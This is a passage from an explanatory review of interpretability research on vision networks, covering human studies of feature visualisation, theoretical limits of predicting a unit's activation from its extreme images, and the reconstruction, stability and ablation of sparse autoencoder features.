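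A high score means only that a unit's strongest images look alike. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, because many of its random units responded to colour. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits the question into several automated measures, including how clearly a unit's images share a theme and whether they show more than one. Its user studies compare these measures with human judgements.

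### A flaw in the two-photograph task

Participants can choose correctly by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating references all show corn and so does one of the two new photographs, the other must be the answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy was still 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing.

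This reverses one of the 2023 comparisons. The ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and the transformer was 27 points above its own. The automated score also uses the weakly activating images, so its ranking of 835 networks may have the same problem. The advantage of photographs over generated images probably doesn't depend on this flaw, because photographs also had an advantage in the 2020 experiment when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

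### Sparse features and new prediction tasks

All these human experiments tested ordinary units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared such units with directions found by CRAFT. They used 80 channels from each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each channel, they took its 300 strongest images, factorised the layer's activations into ten directions, and selected the direction that was most often the strongest in those images. In three experiments with 481 people, participants did better on the directions than on the channels, especially in deeper layers. The ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than VGG16, but only when the comparison used directions. Comparing networks by their channels can therefore understate how interpretable a network is if it mixes its features more.

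Evidence on sparse autoencoders is less consistent. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, raters favoured sparse features over neurons, but they only answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" and did not have to predict anything. Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automated score to two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic improvement over the original layer, in what they describe as a first exploratory analysis.

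In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants could not answer by elimination, because they were not choosing between two photographs. For each sparse feature, they saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

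The score for a click depends on how the activation at that point ranks among all the pixels in the photograph. A click where the activation equals the photograph's average scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest point scores 1. For example, if the average is higher than 60% of the pixels and the clicked point is higher than 80%, the click ranks halfway between the average and the top and scores 0.75.

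The table shows the results for six vision transformers, with click scores out of 100. The first two learned from labelled images, and the others are "foundation models", which learned from images alone or from images with text. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Network | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
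| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at predicting where those features would be active and agreed least about what the features were. This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can seem easy to understand without helping people make predictions.

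All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Colin and colleagues conclude that greater capability isn't the reason, because accuracy didn't correlate significantly with scores on either task. But with only six networks, a correlation has to be very strong to be significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, similar to the −0.54 for 835 networks, so a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is still possible. Features that were active in a small area were easier to predict, and DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did much better than DINOv2.

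### Replies to the experiments

One reply is that the early experiments tested a method from 2017. Fel and colleagues found that MACO images helped people more than the 2017 ones did, using a version of the covered-square task with 19 ImageNet classes and three networks. MACO images without the transparency map multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no images, which would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to about 79%, for example.

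But the experiment had no group that saw photographs, so it can't show whether MACO's images now help as much as photographs do. It also tested only output classes, such as broccoli and peacocks. Participants who recognised broccoli in the generated image could choose the copy where the broccoli was visible, and the word "broccoli" might have helped them just as much. Units inside a network have no such names. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests repeating the experiment with directions such as those from CRAFT. VITAL and EnergyDPS are newer, but their studies with human raters did not include a prediction task.

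Another objection is that the two-photograph task uses extreme images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having participants judge less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with photographs as references fell sharply, and accuracy with generated images fell almost to chance. The original task therefore makes units look easier to understand than they are, but generated images do no better in the harder version. None of these experiments tested whether people could predict a network's response to an unusual image, such as a whale with a baseball pasted beside it, where generated images might be more useful than ordinary photographs.

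Defenders also point out that researchers normally look at generated images and photographs together. The 2021 experiment tested this combination, and participants did no better with five photographs and four generated images than with nine photographs. However, the generated images replaced some photographs instead of being added to them, and the test used only the covered squares. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* added a generated image to nine photographs, but every participant saw both. Repeating that experiment with a group that sees only the photographs and heat maps would show whether the MACO image helps.

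## Whether a unit's favourite image describes its ordinary behaviour

Photographs may help people predict a unit's behaviour better than generated images do because the network processes the two kinds of image differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) suggest and test this explanation in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualisation method unreliable if a unit's picture can change while the unit's behaviour on relevant images stays the same. Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its generated images mislead while its accuracy barely changes. Most developers have no reason to do this, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the problem in an unaltered GoogLeNet and analysed what one can conclude in theory from a unit's favourite image.

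### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check uses class logits because it is clear what each one should detect. A photograph of a tabby cat activates neurons for fur, whiskers and paws in the layers before the "tabby cat" logit. If the image generated for that logit shows how the network recognises tabby cats, it should activate many of the same neurons.

For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues calculated how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and a generated image of the same class. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the layer's neurons by activation for each image and compares the rankings. They then rescaled the result:

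score = (r_generated − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

Suppose the average correlation in some layer is 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.21 between a photograph and a generated image. The score is then (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1. A score of 1 means the generated image resembles the photographs as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

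The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose after that. In most of the network, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a generated image of a cat as to those for a photograph of a pizza. Some rise at the end is unavoidable, because the search maximises a logit that the network computes directly from its final channels. Low scores in the earliest layers don't matter much, since a useful picture may have unusual colours and edges. Low scores in the middle layers matter most, because some of those layers respond to parts of objects, which a good picture of a class should get right.

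Comparing every pair of images would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes, ten generated images for each, and a sample of the pairs. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The generated images are unlike the training data, but ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain their low scores. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison between photographs using two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. Even for NINCO, GoogLeNet processed two photographs of the same class much more similarly than it processed an ImageNet photograph and a generated image, except in the last few layers. However, generated images may differ more from ImageNet than either collection does.

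The check may be too strict because it compares neurons rather than channels, so the position of each feature affects the score. Photographs tend to show one object near the centre, while an image generated for a class often scatters fragments over the whole frame. Such an image could contain the right features in unusual places and still score badly. Comparing the average activation of each channel would show how much of the difference comes from position.

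Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is narrower than that, covering only class logits in one network and one method from 2017, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. Still, the result undermines the assumption that an image which strongly activates a logit must do so in the same way that natural images do.

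### Why a high score is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues check whether a visualisation activates the network much as photographs do, and they describe this check as necessary but not sufficient. In their example, every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass alone. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Real photographs pass automatically, whether or not they reveal what a unit responds to.

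*Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that does well on the check. It starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and looks for

x* = arg max [a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖],

where a is the unit's activation, h contains the activations of an earlier layer, and λ sets how closely the image must stay to the photograph. Conventional visualisations again scored poorly. The accentuated images resembled photographs of their class, layer by layer, even more than those photographs resembled one another. This is less strange than it sounds, because an image that exaggerates what the photographs have in common can be closer to each of them than they are to each other.

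This success comes partly from the method's design, which starts from a photograph and penalises unusual activations. With λ at zero, the images looked less natural and more like conventional visualisations. In one of the paper's examples, the method raised the "school bus" logit for a photograph of an iguana. The picture changed substantially, although that logit was among those the photograph suppressed most. The result could still mislead a viewer into thinking that the network had seen something like a bus in the iguana. The paper therefore adds an attribution map, which hides areas that did not contribute to the unit's activation in the original photograph.

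Görgün and colleagues did not report this check for VITAL. Their closest test was a map of the activations in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer for five breeds of dog. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the correct breeds, while images made with the Fourier method all fell at one point far from any photograph. But this is weak evidence about the rest of the network, because the layer is so close to the output. VITAL also optimises its images to match the activations of real images in several layers, so a good score would partly reflect that objective. The matching ignores position, so VITAL could still fail a neuron-by-neuron comparison.

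The EnergyDPS paper, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, relied on raters and automatic measures of image quality. Its diffusion model makes the pictures look more natural, but a network may still not process them as it does photographs. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compared photographs with matching diffusion-generated images and found that hidden neurons responded more weakly to the generated ones. Those images were not feature visualisations, so the result is a reason to test whether networks process EnergyDPS images as they do photographs, not evidence that they don't.

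### Two functions with the same extremes

The theoretical part of the critique doesn't depend on how a network processes the picture. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They suppose that the search works perfectly, finding the images with the lowest and highest activations and the values of those activations. They then ask whether this is enough to predict f(x) for any other image x.

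Görgün and colleagues found that a neuron's generated "favourite image" often activated it less strongly than some photographs did. They compared generated images with the 50 photographs that most activated each of 90 hidden neurons in ResNet-50. A Fourier image activated the neuron more strongly than one of these photographs in about 31% of comparisons, a MACO image in 26% and a VITAL image in 56%.

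An image with a single pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose one unit computes f(x) = x, where x is the pixel's value from 0 to 1. Another computes g(x) = 0.1x up to x = 0.9, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. Both units have their minimum output, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1.

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
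| g(x) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1 |

A perfect visualisation would produce the same two pictures for both units. But at x = 0.8, f is close to its maximum and g is close to its minimum. Anyone who sees only the pictures must make the same prediction for both units, so they will be wrong by at least (0.8 − 0.08)/2 = 0.36 for one of them. The function g is simple enough for a network with two hidden neurons to compute, as 0.1 max(0, x) + 9 max(0, x − 0.9).

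In a worse pair, one function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1, while the other climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. They differ by 1 at the midpoint, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Tilting the flat parts slightly gives each function a single minimum and maximum and hardly changes the difference.) Someone who always guesses 0.5 without looking at any picture is never wrong by more than 0.5, so in this worst case the pictures add nothing to knowing the range.

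The theorem generalises this argument to any rule that predicts a unit's activation from the images that activate it least and most. For any such rule and any unit in a neural network, there is another network unit with the same extremes for which the rule's largest error is at least half the activation range.

### What extra knowledge restores a guarantee

More knowledge about the function might rule out the troublesome alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether, under increasingly strong assumptions about the function, one could predict the activation exactly, predict it within a fixed error, or at least tell whether it was closer to the maximum or the minimum.

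| What one knows about the function | Can one predict the activation? | Can one tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
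| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions f and g rise throughout, consist of straight pieces and are convex, so this one pair defeats several of the assumptions.

A limit on the slope is more useful. If the slope of a one-pixel function can't exceed 1, the function can only get from 0 to 1 along the straight line f(x) = x. With a limit of 1.2, the activation at 0.8 must lie between 0.76 and 0.96, which is a good prediction. With a limit of 2, the activation at the midpoint could be anything from 0 to 1. Ordinary networks probably have slopes too steep for good predictions, since adversarial examples show that tiny changes to an image can change an output greatly. Training against such examples tends to reduce the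 slope, which fits the finding that generated images helped people more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one.

The failure for weighted sums is surprising, because they are so simple. Take two units that look at an image with pixels p and q:

- unit A computes 0.9p − 0.1q + 0.1;
- unit B computes 0.1p − 0.9q + 0.9.

Two hypothetical units, A and B, each respond to two pixels, p and q. Both give their highest output, 1, when p is bright and q is dark, and their lowest, 0, when p is dark and q is bright. When both pixels are bright, A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 0.1. The units have the same favourite image, but A responds mainly to the brightness of p and B to the darkness of q. Nguyen and colleagues' bird on a branch raises the same problem for dataset examples.

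Units A and B have the same favourite image because each pixel is restricted to values between 0 and 1. If the search instead limits the overall magnitude of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the best image for a weighted sum is proportional to its weights. It would show mostly p for unit A and mostly q for unit B. Geirhos and colleagues note that a suitable regulariser could therefore restore reliable prediction for such functions. Deep networks are not weighted sums, so for them this fix is at best approximate.

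### Do worst cases matter for trained networks?

The theorem is about the worst case, so it may have little to do with the networks people use. The "trained network" in the table can have any training data, including data chosen to produce the counterexample, whereas GoogLeNet was trained on photographs. Under the theorem, a prediction also fails if it is badly wrong for a single image, and most combinations of 150,528 pixel values look like static. Errors on such images don't matter to someone who only wants to know about photographs.

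Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn. They accept that some training data may make such functions more or less likely, and they leave the typical case as an open problem. They also see no conflict with the experiments in which people predicted GoogLeNet's channels better than chance. A person's way of reading the pictures can suit many real units even though it fails for others, but the picture doesn't show which kind of unit the person is looking at.

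One study tested whether simpler units are easier to understand in practice. For 84 GoogLeNet units, it ran the usual search for the unit's favourite image, starting from strongly activating photographs, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction. Units whose gradient turned less during the first steps were easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). However, the straightness of the whole path had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02), so the results support the theory only weakly.

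*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the most probable point in a high-dimensional space can be very unlike a typical sample, which is a reason for concern that doesn't rely on contrived functions. If every pixel value comes independently from a bell curve centred on grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but practically every sample is noisy. An image that maximises activation plus some measure of naturalness is likewise a peak rather than a typical sample, so it may resemble almost none of the images that activate the unit in ordinary use.

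I would take the theorem as showing that a picture alone cannot provide a guarantee.

 It gives no estimate of how often the pictures mislead about real units, which only experiments can measure.

### Photographs from the whole range of activations

Researchers usually look at generated images alongside dataset examples, which add information that the theorem leaves out. In the one-pixel case, a single example with an activation of 0.08 at x = 0.8 rules out f.

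Showing only the strongest examples, as is usual, helps less. The theoretical argument still applies, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ near them. There is also evidence of the problem in real networks. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which uses CLIP to describe neurons in words, found that its descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well. Images drawn from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different concepts that were only slightly related to the description, partly because the collection contained few images of each concept. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. They instead describe a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts,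 and test the description by using it to predict activations on new images.

It is better to sample images from the whole range of activations. Gorton divided the range from zero to each feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and drew random examples from each. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also extends logical formulas to lower activations, because a very high threshold gives only a partial view of a neuron. Such samples would show the difference between f and g, but they still cover only the kinds of photographs in the collection. Someone who controls the network can also make the strongest examples misleading.

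### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploratory use, to suggest hypotheses, but not for confirmatory use, as evidence that those hypotheses are true. The baseball stitching in GoogLeNet's activation atlas is a good example of exploratory use, because the researchers went on to test the hypothesis it suggested on photographs of whales. If the picture had been misleading, the hypothesis would have failed the test and the researchers would have lost little.

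Exploratory use needs no guarantee, but researchers waste time when they follow misleading pictures, and they may never test for a fault that no picture shows. The second problem is serious for an auditor. A regulator who looks through a company's visualisations and sees nothing suspicious has learned little about whether the network is safe, especially if the company could have altered the network.

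The distinction also affects which picture researchers should show. Bladon and Bent ran their search several times for a face-selective brain region and found that the run with the highest predicted response did not give the clearest face. They recommend looking at all the runs to choose a representative picture. This is sensible for exploration, but a picture chosen because it looks like a face can't serve as evidence that the region responds to faces. For that, their model would have to predict stronger responses to photographs of faces than to other photographs selected in advance.

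## What a list of features leaves unexplained

If every feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary came with a correct picture, a researcher could look up what the features active on a photograph mean. The researcher would still not know how much of the layer's activity the dictionary misses or which features affected the network's answer.

### What the dictionary fails to reproduce

A sparse autoencoder's approximation ĥ never quite equals the layer's original activations h. One can report how much of the variation in h the approximation explains, but later layers may depend heavily on a small part that is missing. Researchers therefore also put ĥ in the place of h, run the rest of the network and record how much its loss rises. For comparison, they repeat the measurement with the activations set to zero. The share of the loss recovered is

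(L_zero − L_swapped) / (L_zero − L_original),

so 100% means that the swap did no harm, and 0% means that it did as much harm as deleting the activations.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 49,152 features on a network that represents each token with 768 numbers. The table shows some of their results for the MLP outputs in layers 0 and 1.

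| Layer and sparsity penalty | Variation explained | Active features per token | Original loss | Loss after swap | Loss after zeroing | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, strong | 89.2% | 57 | 3.412 | 3.501 | 4.339 | 90.35% |
| 1, strong | 81.7% | 250 | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 91.42% |
| 1, weak | 98.4% | 1,479 | 3.415 | 3.477 | 16.309 | 99.52% |

With the strong penalty, both dictionaries recover just over 90% of the loss, but the loss rises by 0.09 in layer 0 and by 1.11 in layer 1. For this kind of loss, a rise of 1.11 means that the probability of the correct answer typically falls to about a third of what it was. The percentage for layer 1 is still high because it is measured against zeroing the layer, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. A weaker penalty removes most of the added loss, but the description then needs 1,479 active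 features for 768 numbers, so it is hardly simpler than the activations themselves.

Joseph and colleagues also report 100.0% recovery in eleven layers for dictionaries that left 17% to 32% of the variation unexplained. This is weak evidence of good reconstruction, because by this measure the network had little performance to lose. Its original loss in that test was 6.762, and guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.908.

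A larger dictionary doesn't always help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that autoencoders with larger dictionaries reconstructed test images better on COCO, a varied collection of everyday photographs. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, two of the three types of autoencoder got worse as their dictionaries grew, probably because they overfitted.

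The missing part may not matter for every purpose. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the activations of CLIP's class token with sums of sparse features, classification accuracy stayed almost the same or rose slightly. For patch tokens, the result depended on which layers' activations they replaced. But a network's average accuracy can stay the same even when its predictions for some images change, so anyone explaining a single prediction should check that the replacement leaves that prediction unchanged.

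### Dictionaries that differ from run to run

Autoencoders start from random weights, and a different start can lead to different features. To measure this, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, pair each direction in one dictionary with a direction in another. They choose the pairing π that makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. For two dictionaries of n directions, all of length one,

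stability = max over π of (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ · d′_π(i).

Identical dictionaries score 1, even if they list their features in a different order.

Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed, and measured the average cosine similarity between matched features from different runs. The TopK autoencoder, a common type that keeps only the largest few features for each token, scored 0.542. In one run, the second most important feature for "rabbit" had no convincing counterpart in another run (the cosine similarity was 0.58). As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take a score of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts return and the other half are new. This doesn't follow from the average alone, because the score would be the same if every direction had turned by 57 degrees.

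The proposed remedy is to require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. To make this practical, the method condenses the activations into 32,000 cluster centres and averages those. A relaxed version allows small deviations from the averages.

| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
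| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.927 |

This is a large gain with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, but part of it may come from how training starts. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary begins as a copy of some of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres also share their starting directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, cites Brzozowski and Chung, who traced the stability of archetypal autoencoders to their initialisation and the measure used.

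A stable dictionary could also be wrong in the same way every time. To check, Fel and colleagues made collages, each showing four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and looked for a feature for each object that indicated whether it was present. With DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder was right 94.5% of the time and TopK 81.4%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. The constraint therefore seems to improve the features as well as their stability.

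Two features can point the same way and still respond to different parts of an image, so Li compared their effects. He subtracted a feature's contribution from every token, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change δ in the output. He then did the same with the matching feature from another run, which gave a change δ′. A pair passes if

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25.

A match whose effect has the right direction but half the size barely passes. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. The pass rate was 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. In layer 6 of DINOv2, only 50 of 640 features passed with their matches in all four other dictionaries. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed.

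One possible explanation is that the second dictionary splits a feature into several, so Li also allowed weighted combinations of all the second dictionary's features. In layer 6 of DINOv2, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345.

Two different dictionaries might still describe the same network equally well. In *SALVE*, the features varied across ten autoencoders, but suppressing the main feature of a class had much the same effect each time. However, those features lie so near the output that almost any dictionary should contain a feature close to each class.

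### Features that matter only in combination

A list describes features one at a time, but a later unit may respond to a combination of them. Suppose a is 1 when an image contains stripes and b is 1 when it contains a horse shape, and each is 0 otherwise. The table shows two units that a network could easily compute from a and b.

| Stripes (a) | Horse shape (b) | "Both" unit: max(0, a + b − 1) | "Either" unit: min(1, a + b) |
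|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an image contains neither stripes nor a horse shape, adding just one of them has no effect on the "both" unit. If an image contains both, removing just one has no effect on the "either" unit. A researcher who only adds single features will miss how the "both" unit depends on them, and one who only removes single features will miss how the "either" unit does.

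Dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches off some units at each step. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) point out that copying information into several directions can make a network robust to this, and that removing directions then does harm only once all the copies are gone. They trained networks with dropout to memorise random labels for handwritten digits. Accuracy fell little until the share of units they removed reached the share that dropout had switched off during training, and then it fell quickly.

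Joseph and colleagues amplified 12,000 features of CLIP's layer 11 one at a time and measured whether the output concentrated on a few words from a list. Only 1,322 had a clear effect. The others may work only in combination with other features, do very little, or represent something missing from the list.

Nobody could test every combination, since a dictionary of 32,000 features has about 512 million pairs. Sparsity leaves fewer combinations to test for any one image. If only eight features are active at a token, that token has 28 active pairs, although features at different tokens can also interact.

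### Regions instead of directions

Treating each feature as an independent direction may also be a mistake. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 32,000 DINOv2 features from an archetypal autoencoder that allowed eight active features per token. Some pairs of features pointed in almost opposite directions and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts. Features that mattered for the same task overlapped more than random ones. Three features were active throughout the dataset and encoded whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. These findings differ from the simplest account of superposition, in which the directions are nearly perpendicular and each feature is rarely active.

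Some of this overlap may come from the autoencoder. *Archetypal SAE* also compares dictionaries on DINOv2. The relaxed archetypal dictionary scored 0.973 on coherence, a measure of overlap between directions, while TopK scored 0.728.

Fel and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of weighted averages, each taken within a group of landmarks called archetypes. A token might be mostly rabbit among animals and half brown among colours:

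0.8 rabbit + 0.2 fox + 0.5 brown + 0.5 white.

The weights within each group add up to one, so a higher weight for "rabbit" means a lower weight for "fox", and the weight for "rabbit" can never exceed 1. If the features were independent directions, each could grow without limit and without affecting the others. The proposal fits how transformers work, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds the heads' outputs.

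The researchers found that ten archetypes per image could reconstruct its tokens as well as the sparse autoencoder did. This comparison favours the archetypes because they were specific to each image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and accept that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They also prove that activations from a single layer generally don't determine the groups uniquely, so identifying them would require information from earlier layers, such as the attention weights.

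If they are right, activation maximisation can overshoot, because moving further along the "rabbit" direction would eventually leave the region where the activations of real rabbit images lie. It would be better to search for an image whose activations match the archetype, much as each image in an activation atlas is made to match an average of activations.

### Removing a feature to see what changes

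A feature can be active and correctly visualised but have no influence on the output. Ablation tests for this by setting the feature to a fixed value, usually zero, and running the rest of the network. Editing is more flexible because it can weaken or strengthen a feature by any amount.

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to ask whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured

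selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then removed units one at a time and recorded the rise in the test loss. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

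This was an early warning against assuming that the units easiest to name are the ones a network needs. But Morcos and colleagues measured the loss over all classes together. A unit that matters only for cats affects about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, so it could be vital for recognising cats and still look unimportant. Setting a unit to its average activation also did more damage than setting it to zero, so the results depend on the replacement value.

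*SALVE*, from December 2025, edits sparse features by changing the weights between the last hidden layer and the class scores. To suppress a feature, it replaces each weight w by

w′ = w × max(0, 1 − α|c|),

where c is the channel's component in the feature's direction and α is the strength of the edit. Suppose that a "church" logit of 10 consists of 6 from one channel, with c = 0.8, and 4 from another, with c = 0.1. At α = 1, the contributions shrink to 1.2 and 3.6, and the logit falls to 4.8. If other channels give "golf ball" a logit of 7, the network changes its answer. *SALVE* reports such a change for a photograph that contained both a church and a golf ball.

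*SALVE* suppressed the "church" feature in a ten-class ResNet-18. Accuracy on test images of churches fell to nearly zero, and accuracy on the other nine classes changed little. This result is not very surprising, because *SALVE* had selected the feature for being the most active one on churches. The same kind of edit also worked on a vision transformer.

The strongest images for a "tower" feature included both churches and petrol pumps, but suppressing the feature lowered accuracy mainly on petrol pumps, and strengthening it raised accuracy on them. The network apparently needed the feature to recognise old, column-shaped pumps, while churches had other cues, such as stained glass. The images alone could not have revealed this difference. Suppressing the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. *SALVE* concludes that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against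 chain saws, but suppression shrinks whole channels, so the change could also be a side effect on other features that use those channels.

### Names that fit only the strongest images

Naming a feature after the patches that activate it most strongly can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature's activation is 9 on each of 10 tissue patches, all full of lymphocytes, and 2 on each of another 1,000. Of those 1,000, 300 contain lymphocytes and 700 show different cells with small, dark nuclei. A pathologist who sees the ten strongest patches will call the feature "lymphocytes", and a generated image will probably show lymphocytes too. But the name is wrong for 700 of the 1,010 patches on which the feature is active, and the ten strongest account for only 90 of its total activation of 2,090.

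Example images also depend on the activation threshold, as in the earlier case of tennis courts and tennis balls. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* addresses this problem with theory and a small simulation, but does not count wrong labels in a real network.

A name can also misdescribe a feature when its activations are strong. One DINOv2 feature in *Archetypal SAE* responded to barbers but not to their clients, so "barber's shop" would fit its images but not what it detects. In another case, the words that a CLIP feature promoted most included "sand", "desert", "floor" and "shell", and Joseph and colleagues suspect that their vocabulary had no term for what the feature represents.

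*Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that for rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. The feature still depended on the animal, because it disappeared when the researchers removed the animal from the image. A heat map would not show this dependence and would suggest instead that DINOv2 relied on the background. The researchers call such features "Elsewhere" concepts.

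### A diagnosis of lymphoma

Suppose a network labels a tissue patch "lymphoma", and a feature called "dense lymphocytes" is strongly active. Even if the feature's picture and name are correct, the diagnosis may not have depended on it. The invented scores below show what a test of this might find.

| Activations passed to the later layers | Lymphoma logit | Melanoma logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 4.0 |
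| Reconstruction from the dictionary | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Reconstruction without "dense lymphocytes" | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Reconstruction without "dense lymphocytes" and "small dark nuclei" | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The dictionary misses 0.5 of the lymphoma score. Removing "dense lymphocytes" lowers the score by another 0.3 and leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but removing "small dark nuclei" as well reverses the diagnosis. This suggests that one feature can largely replace the other, though a pathologist who saw only the first removal might conclude that "dense lymphocytes" hardly mattered. If the score after both removals had been 5.0, the diagnosis would have rested mostly on something other than these two features. One would also want to repeat the test with a dictionary from another training run.

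*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* includes no test of this kind. Zafeiriou and colleagues came closer when they removed named features from their prostate cancer grader.

### Finding faults with an incomplete list

Defenders of sparse features can reply that finding a fault takes only one feature that points to it and one test that confirms it, not a complete explanation. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes this view and treats sparse features as hypotheses to test. However, the lack of a feature doesn't rule out a fault. A network may use hair colour even if the dictionary has no feature for it, because the information may be in the part of the network's activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

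Joseph and colleagues provide some evidence for the defence. They used CLIP to classify the gender of people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and suppressed features related to blond hair. Accuracy for the group that CLIP classified worst rose from 77.8% to as much as 86.7%, and overall accuracy also improved. Removing random features or single neurons raised the worst group's accuracy to at most 78.9% and 80.6%, respectively.

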